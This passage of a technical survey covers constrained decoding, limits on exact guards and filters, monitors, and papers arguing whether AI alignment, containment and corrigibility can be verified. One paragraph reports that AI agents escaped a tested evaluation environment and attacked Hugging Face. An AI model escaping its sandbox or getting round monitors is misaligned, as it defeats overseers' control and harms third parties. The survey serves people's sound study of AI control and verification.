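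The delay is now small for JSON. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on vLLM, a common program for running language models. Enforcing JSON slowed them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second with eight requests at once. Keeping the delay small is harder with agents because each request may offer different tools, which means the engine has to prepare a new grammar. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that the new version of the engine cut this preparation from over a second to about 10 milliseconds, and that models using it were at most 6% slower than models without constraints.

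Complex grammars can still cause long delays. On part of the database language SQL, *GRID* (2026) reports a median of 72 microseconds per mask for XGrammar, but the slowest 1% of masks took over 25 milliseconds. By comparison, Qwen3-8B needed about 7 milliseconds per token in Verma's test. Some grammars make engines time out. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that a grammar treats alike, so the engine has fewer to check. On tasks where an engine alone timed out, this cut the total running time to 1.2–2 times that of unconstrained generation.

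### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking keeps the text valid, but it can distort the relative probabilities of valid texts. Suppose a model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations of "a" are valid, while all its continuations of "b" are.

| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Probability of starting this way and being valid | Share of valid texts | Share with masking |
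|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| b | 10% | 100% | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

Without a mask, the model produces a valid text 10.9% of the time, and only about 8% of those texts start with "a". The mask permits both first tokens because both can lead to a valid text, so "a" keeps its 90% probability. After "a", the mask allows only the few valid continuations, however unlikely they were without it. The mask makes no valid text less likely, but it moves all the probability of invalid texts to valid texts that start with "a".

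Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts would give the right proportions. This takes about nine attempts per valid text in this example, and would take about a million if only one text in a million were valid.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it gets right about 90% of the time. They then masked its output with a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time and the mask then allowed only 00000.

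To sample valid texts in the right proportions, a decoder has to choose each token with a probability proportional to

P(token) × c(token),

where P is the model's probability for the token and c is the probability that the text would turn out valid if the model continued freely from there. In the example with "a" and "b", this gives 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero.

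Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from earlier samples. It starts with the same values as masking. After each sample, it uses the probabilities of the tokens that the mask removed to lower its estimates along that path. For example, once it has generated 00000, it has the exact value of c for a first digit of 0, which is very small. The estimates converge to the true values, but sometimes slowly. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct answer in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely answer, ASAp was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking.

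Later methods try to avoid this repeated sampling. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict c from the parser's state and the next token, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On average, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, by a standard measure of divergence. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the language model with the mask in place.

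### Why an exact correction is hard

The output layer that Ahmed and colleagues built for labels such as "cat" and "animal" also gives forbidden combinations zero probability and rescales the rest. But it keeps the permitted combinations in the right proportions, because a circuit computes their total probability. A language model generally has no such circuit, since each token's probability can depend on all the text before it.

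*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing the total probability of the texts that meet a constraint is #P-hard, even when the only constraint is the text's length. The proof uses a model that writes a random bit for each variable of a logical formula. The model then stops if the bits satisfy the formula, and otherwise writes one more token before stopping. Each step is quick to compute, and the probability of the shorter length is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For "A or B", three of the four assignments do, so the probability is 75%. A method that computed this probability for every such model could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula.

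An automaton can easily check a text's length, so the difficulty comes from the model. If each token depended only on a small internal state, as in a hidden Markov model, the total would be easy to compute for any constraint an automaton can check. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, use a hidden Markov model as a stand-in for the language model when they estimate c.

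With more expressive constraints, even computing the mask can be hard. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers texts that contain a 3SAT formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A program can check a finished text quickly. But computing the mask at the end of the formula requires determining whether any satisfying assignment exists, which is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no model that computes each next-token probability in polynomial time can produce all the valid texts and no others. A guard that checks finished texts avoids this difficulty, but it can only discard an invalid text and perhaps request another.

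### Valid form and correct content

A mask that enforces JSON can also affect whether the answer is right. Verma gave three models school mathematics problems and compared free text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON enforced by a mask. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
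| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON made little difference or helped, but enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 percentage points. The distortion that Park and colleagues describe may partly explain the drop, though Verma did not test this. Qwen3-8B's score fell by only about one point, so a developer would have to measure the effect for each model.

Verma also tested tool calls. A mask raised the share of well-formed calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that named the right function with the right arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. With or without the mask, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B formatted every call correctly, but about 45% of their calls had the wrong function or wrong arguments.

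### When an exact guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) determine which policies on text a guard can enforce without error. They define a policy as any fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the finished output and always reaches a verdict. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. They assume the model can produce every finite text in response to some prompt.

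Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm determines for every text whether the policy forbids it.

If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the decision algorithm on each output. Conversely, an exact guard gives us an algorithm for deciding whether any text is forbidden. The guard's verdict is reliable only for outputs that the model can give in response to the prompt, so we first need a prompt that can produce the text. To find one, we run the model on all combinations of prompts and random choices, in a fixed order, until the text appears. The search must end because the model can produce every text. We then give the guard the text and the prompt we found, and its verdict is correct.

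If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Suppose a guard were wrong about only 50 texts. A programmer could add a list of those texts with the right answers, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. So a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and one that passes everything permitted also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. Using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't change this. Neither does letting the guard make random choices, since every randomised guard misjudges some output with a probability of at least one half.

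### Banned phrases, arithmetic and programs

Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable. An automaton can read the text once, taking one step per character, and block it if a phrase appears. It can also use some context, for example by banning the word "password" unless the next word is "reset". Rules about matching brackets are decidable too. Even an exact guard for a list of banned phrases doesn't block a harmful text that uses none of them.

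A policy could forbid every false statement of arithmetic and permit every true one. A guard can easily check a calculation such as 17 × 23 = 391, but statements about all whole numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", are harder to check. If an exact guard existed, a program could use it to go through all the statements in order and print the true ones. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a program, so the policy is undecidable. Building the rule into the model doesn't avoid the problem, since any model that produces only true statements of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones.

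A simpler language can make the policy decidable. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about whole numbers is true, provided the statement uses addition but not multiplication. The theorem cannot apply to statements about history or medicine until someone specifies exactly which texts count as false.

The third kind of policy depends on what an output would do if run as a program. Suppose the policy forbids programs that delete a certain file. For any program M, we can write another that first runs M without doing anything else and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if M halts, so an exact guard would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem rules out exact guards for every policy that depends only on a program's results. Amer and colleagues adapt the theorem to the actions a program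 performs while it runs, because a program can do damage without returning a result.

Restricting the policy or the programs also helps here. If the policy forbids only programs that delete the file within 1,000 steps, a guard can run each program in isolation for 1,000 steps and check whether it deletes the file. The same method works if every program the model writes is guaranteed to finish within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the program's text.

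In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already used Rice's theorem to show that a policy on the behaviour of programs in a model's output can be undecidable. They also proved a separate result for outputs of limited length. It assumes a model that follows certain instructions perfectly, and a policy under which the same text may be harmless or harmful depending on what the recipient knows. A guard without that knowledge can exactly enforce only two policies, permitting everything or permitting nothing. Amer and colleagues avoid this complication by treating the policy as a fixed set of texts.

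Amer and colleagues consider one kind of recipient, a reader who perfectly carries out any program contained in a message, with no limits on time or memory. No guard can block all the messages that would lead this reader to a harmful action and pass all the others. No person reads messages this way, and Amer and colleagues say that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Bounded outputs and average error

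Deployed models stop at a maximum length, so they cannot produce every finite text and the theorem does not apply to them. A length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a table with the right verdict for each one is an exact guard. The table exists even if the policy is undecidable for texts of unlimited length. In that case, however, no single program can build the right table for every length limit, because it would decide the whole policy. The table would also be impossibly large. None of this proves that a guard for a particular bounded model must be slow or inaccurate.

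The theorem also implies nothing about a guard's average error rate. If outputs come from a fixed distribution, some finite set of texts accounts for all but a millionth of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never lets a violation through, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in a million uses. It still makes infinitely many mistakes, but only on texts that hardly ever occur. Here too, such a guard always exists, but no algorithm can construct it in every case if the policy is undecidable.

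An average over ordinary use can still mislead if some users are attackers. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the probability that the user is an attacker, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules defined by meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate and the assumed use and adversary. Testers can check such a rule by measurement, as in Ray's tests of judges for personal data.

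### Guards and monitors

No guard can exactly enforce a policy against deleting a file, because a guard has to predict what a program will do from the program's text. A monitor can wait until the program is about to act, so it can enforce the policy exactly if it can detect every action and block it in time.

Amer and colleagues prove a condition for exact monitors that is much like Ray's for gates: an algorithm must be able to decide whether any given finite sequence of actions contains a violation. A list of forbidden actions meets this condition. An undecidable policy on which texts may be delivered does not, because the monitor must judge each text before allowing its delivery. Watching actions therefore helps with an agent that runs commands, but not with a chatbot whose only action is to show its answer to a user. If the harm comes from something the recipient does later, a monitor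 can prevent it only if it also controls the recipient's actions, which is possible for another program but rarely for a person.

### Filters that would take too long

Even if an exact guard exists, it may need far too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have no efficient filter if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

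Their main result, about filters that check prompts, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it in much less than a set amount of computing time. If these puzzles exist, then for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Two further results rule out every polynomial-time prompt filter under weaker assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, these results concern models that cooperate with an attacker.

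For filters that check outputs, Ball and colleagues again assume that time-lock puzzles exist. They show that for every language model there is a second model, with a similar running time, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if it runs for longer than the model does. The definition of harm is part of the construction, so the result does not cover kinds of harm that a quick test can recognise.

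The main result does not rule out filters that use as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that developers could use such a filter in place of the model, and would have to ensure that the filter itself was safe. But a developer might still want both if the filter were good at recognising harm and poor at the model's other tasks.

Ball and colleagues prove that no filtering method works efficiently for every possible model. This result is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, and a filter may work well for a model trained in the usual way. But they argue that such constructions deserve attention because weaknesses in cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, an attacker used one such weakness in a program on the Ethereum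 blockchain to steal over $60 million.

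## Arguments that alignment cannot be verified

The broadest specification anyone proposes for an AI system is alignment, meaning that the system does what people intend and does not harm them. Several papers argue that nobody can ever verify alignment. Most start from the halting problem or Rice's theorem, and one starts from the complexity of checking Boolean formulas. The classical theorems are correct, but the papers often conclude more than their proofs support.

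### A program that does harm if another program halts

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever R would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure that always determines whether running R on D will harm people.

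The proof that no procedure can always correctly predict whether a program will cause harm works like the argument against an exact guard for programs that delete a file. Given any program T and input I, a new program runs T on I and then carries out a fixed harmful action. The new program causes harm only if T halts on I, so a procedure that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem. The argument works for any definition of harm under which the final action is harmful and running T on its own is not.

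Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. But these assumptions don't make every such machine unpredictable. The proof also requires a machine that does harm when the simulated program halts. Suppose an online service runs any code its users submit, in isolation, and displays the result. With unlimited memory it could simulate every program, but if the isolated code can't send email, the service never sends email on a user's behalf.

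The 2016 preprint of the paper said that containment is impossible. The published version says only that "total containment" is impossible, and adds that practical methods would have to accept a small error rate. Requiring some error is still too pessimistic for a verifier that may answer "unknown", because it can be right every time it certifies a system.

### One program or all programs

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to verify particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that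 people can control advanced AI, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Some questions about a program remain undecidable even when the program is fixed. The program in the containment proof can be fixed, with T and I as its input, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. Whether the program does harm on at least one input is formally decidable because the question has a single answer, but the difficulty is proving which answer is correct.

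Some programs may be safe even though a given set of axioms is too weak to prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this cannot be proved in ZF. A program that ran the same search and did harm only if it found a contradiction would then be safe, but its safety could not be proved in ZF either. However, its designers would have to build in this difficulty deliberately.

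Alfonseca and colleagues used much smaller machines to illustrate how hard such predictions are. About 40 five-state Turing machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove which five-state machine runs longest before halting. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. Its computer-checked proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, enough to cover all five-state machines. Algorithms that each handle a large family of machines settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The general halting problem remains undecidable, and deciding whether some six-state machines halt seems to require answering very hard mathematical questions.

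A proof can establish some claims that testing cannot. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares the claim that a program has no exploit with the claim that a theorem has a proof. The first is a "for all" statement, which logicians call Π₁, so no finite number of passed tests can establish it. The second is a "there exists" statement, or Σ₁, so one checked proof is enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation environment that the company had tested and validated. They combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

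Kang and Kim also prove that undecidability remains even when an AI model suggests good candidates. A computer program that searches for exploits and calculates in advance how many candidates to try will miss the exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the suggestions are. Better suggestions can still help it find more of the exploits or proofs that exist.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

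A project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem shows how much this can help. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

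The proofs establish only narrow properties. The proof for a RISC-V library, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that their results are correct. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these proofs, because each concerns particular software.

A trained network is harder to verify than these libraries, partly because "harmful answer" has no exact definition, whereas "memory error" has one that applies to many programs. Programmers also write loops and functions for a purpose, and a proof can follow that structure. If a loop checks that a position exists before reading from it, one argument covers every pass through the loop. Training produces a large set of weights without such explicit steps, so verifiers usually have to calculate bounds and split the problem into cases. Programmers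 can also often rewrite a single line of code that blocks a proof, whereas retraining a network may change its behaviour elsewhere.

The software that runs a neural network is ordinary code, so engineers could prove that it never causes a memory error. Even with that proof, the network could still give harmful answers.

### Systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws a more constructive conclusion from Rice's theorem. It assumes a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, so the paper proposes building models from parts that guarantee alignment.

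Their first requirement is that the system always halts. A feed-forward network always halts, and if its input has L bits, a verifier can run all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment is then decidable, but there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels.

Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make it decidable whether the program ever gives a forbidden output, although the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests otherwise. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and give a forbidden output if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives the forbidden output depends on whether T ever halts, which is undecidable in general. The question becomes decidable if n has an upper limit. It is decidable for Melo and colleagues' example network because the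 network both halts and takes input of a fixed length.

Agents run a model repeatedly, so they may never stop even if each call to the model does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Even with this limit, an agent that reads 1,000 bits at each of 1,000 steps can receive 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of inputs. They recommend designing for closer to 2⁸⁰, but one machine making a billion checks per second would still need about 38 million years to check that many.

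They also suggest giving the agent a reward minus a penalty that grows with time, so that continuing to run eventually becomes worse than stopping. The agent is guaranteed to stop only if it actually maximises the resulting score, which is the kind of claim a verifier was supposed to establish. A counter outside the model avoids this problem, but neither method stops a separate program that the agent has started on another computer.

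Melo and colleagues' less demanding option is to run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with one the judge accepts. This enforcement guarantees that the judge accepts every final output, for any model that always halts. It doesn't conflict with Amer and colleagues' theorem on exact guards, because Melo and colleagues assume the judge is an algorithm. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

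### Systems that change themselves

The main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is that no universal procedure can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Gumbau Mezquita also argues that limits on hardware and input don't solve this problem.

For unlimited inputs, the argument again uses Rice's theorem. For finite systems, it uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical formula holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats each structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But the paper states that the question is decidable for any one fixed finite system, though it may require an infeasible search. A developer who wants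 to certify one model on one type of computer faces this decidable but possibly infeasible problem.

The theorem also allows verifiers that are sound and fast but incomplete. For example, a developer could require an AI to supply a formal proof of safety with each proposed action and block any action without one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that it would also block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This would make the AI less useful, perhaps unacceptably so, but the guarantee would remain sound.

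The paper's second main argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves, modeled by a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its safety status. One condition is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule does not meet this condition if it adopts a new version only after verifying a proof that it is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one.

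The paper concludes from this theorem that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That does not follow, because the theorem concerns all programs and a developer needs a proof about one sequence of versions. Suppose an assistant rewrites its planning software every night but cannot alter the gate that checks its payments against a daily cap. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but one proof about the gate establishes that no version exceeds the cap.

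Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because the supervisor must be as expressive as the system it checks, and so is just as hard to verify. If the supervisor only observes outputs on a finite set of inputs, the system can misbehave on the others. But a proof checker avoids both problems. It can be a fixed program that always halts, and it only has to confirm that each step of a supplied proof follows the rules. Blanchard and colleagues' checker did this for machines that run forever. Similarly, Reluplex proved properties of ACAS Xu networks for infinitely many inputs. People still have to trust the checker, but it doesn't need the abilities of the system it checks.

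In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems behave in undecidable ways. Like the other arguments, this one concerns a whole class of behaviour and does not rule out proofs of particular properties.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification becomes infeasible just when it is most needed. More capable AI systems can do more damage, so society tolerates fewer errors. Yao claims that verifying safety is co-NP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances".

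The proof uses a Boolean formula with m variables to define a policy, which in Yao's sense is a function from inputs to outputs. The policy gives a safe output when the input makes the formula true and an unsafe one otherwise. It is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is co-NP-complete. This part of the argument is sound, and the result resembles the one for ReLU networks.

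The claim about non-zero tolerances is much weaker than it sounds. For m-bit inputs, the proof requires a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, but a single unsafe input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the tolerance permits no errors. Yao applies the result to a limit of one error in a billion, which is below 2⁻ᵐ only for inputs of at most 29 bits. A computer can test all 537 million 29-bit inputs. For inputs of 1,000 bits, the proof covers only tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

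Above that threshold, deciding exactly whether the error rate is within a limit can still be hard, because it involves counting the inputs that cause errors. But about three billion random tests without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, if the tests represent actual use.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice, and answers that a capable, misaligned AI will seek out the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests. But those cases are the worst inputs to a given system, whereas co-NP-completeness is about the systems that are hardest to verify. A proof that an ACAS Xu network has some property already covers the worst input, and may take only minutes to find, so an adversary makes verification harder only by influencing the system's design.

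Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all possible weight settings, so a random setting has no chance of being robustly safe. A counterexample is a network with one weight, w, that computes w × x for x between 0 and 1 and is safe if its output is at most 1. Every w up to 1 is safe, and w = 0.5 remains safe after any small change.

The proof defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights and calls a network safe if the margin is at least ε. If a network's margin is above ε, continuity implies that all sufficiently similar networks are also safe, which contradicts the theorem. The proof instead assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below ε. Yao's experiment also fits the theorem badly. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) kept the probability of a hazard to 1% or less. Such policies are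 rare, but if they formed a set of measure zero, the sample would almost certainly contain none.

Two further results assume, but do not show, that safe systems are this scarce. One is that training almost never reaches a safe network, and the other is that no learning algorithm can reduce the expected risk to zero with finite data. Yao also names systems that are safe by construction as a possible way forward, so even this paper does not rule out every kind of guarantee.

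### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general form for such guarantees. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The small water tank, whose valve must stay open for at least two steps, has a simple version of each.

| Component | Purpose | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the environment can respond | An open valve adds 1 or 2 units, and a closed one lets 0 or 1 drain |
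| Safety specification | Defines what is acceptable | The level stays between 1 and 5 |
| Verifier | Establishes that the system meets the specification in the model | The backward computation finds the safe actions |

The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs or a sound upper bound on the probability of one. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. Where the designers are unsure, it should preferably allow more possibilities than can occur, as the shield for the tank does with the unknown amount of water.

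Describing the world is much harder for an office assistant, which may be able to send data in ways the model omits, such as through calendar invitations. Uncertainty about the model also limits the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then only about 1%.

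*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the argument from Rice's theorem by asking for a guarantee about a particular system, which its designers can build with verification in mind. So far, such guarantees exist for restricted systems, such as shielded agents in small environments, but not for any general-purpose AI system that acts freely among people.

### Corrigibility over a limited horizon

Another approach is to verify a narrower property than alignment, such as corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from shutting it down, must not try to cause its own shutdown, must not build successors that disobey shutdown commands, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

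Nayebi gives the agent five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can never compensate for disobedience. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for a person's approval earns 7 points for deference, and acting without it earns −7, a difference of 14. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together change the total by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, and waiting also leaves the switch working, so the best choice is always to wait.

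Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this total meets the relevant criteria in a single round, and gives bounds for agents that learn the scores imperfectly. With the weights above, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the agent's choices are within 0.01 of the best, the chance of a failure is at most about 12%. But that error limit must hold in every possible situation, and checking this for a score computed by a neural network is another verification problem.

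Someone might also hack the agent and replace its program. Nayebi proves, again using the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility.

With a fixed horizon, a checker no longer has to predict what happens over unlimited time. Nayebi shows that it can then certify safety in randomised polynomial time, which is fast but has a small chance of error. Developers could also use a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that the agent passed without revealing private details. A certificate for 1,000 steps does not cover step 1,001, so someone would have to renew it or stop the agent.

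Corrigibility is also different from alignment. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good on average, and that a beneficial agent can fail to be corrigible. Nayebi's own agent is beneficial on average under further assumptions, including that the person switches it off whenever its action is expected to do more harm than shutting down.

### Definitions of harm

All these proposals need someone to define what the system must do. The impossibility proofs hold for almost any definition, so Alfonseca and colleagues could leave "harm" undefined. A proof that a particular system is safe needs a particular definition, and Melo and colleagues' judge and Yao's measure of harm are placeholders for one. Nayebi defines truthfulness exactly, but only for statements in a finite formal language about the current state and what the agent observes.

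Even simple definitions of harm can disagree. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid a fatal crash and breaks a passenger's arm. The car harmed the passenger if harm means making someone worse off than before, but not if it means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A verifier could therefore prove that a car causes no harm under one definition even though it does under the other.

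*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes three difficulties in specifying alignment. First, people disagree about what AI should be aligned to. Second, even after they choose a target, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will cause. For example, helping a drug company design a protein interaction may be harmless until a new pathogen turns out to use a similar one. Third, the target can change, partly because AI systems influence the values by which people later judge them.

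These difficulties also affect much narrower specifications. Großmann describes a method for removing gender stereotypes from a language model's numerical representations of words. Its designers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". People have to decide which associations should be removed before a computer can check whether the method removed them.

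Großmann accepts that developers can specify and achieve some narrow goals, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. For broader goals, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose principles that come from a fair process, so that people don't first have to agree on a single set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one correct set of values exists, but notes that people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair. Someone would also have to translate the principles into a formal language before a verifier could use them.
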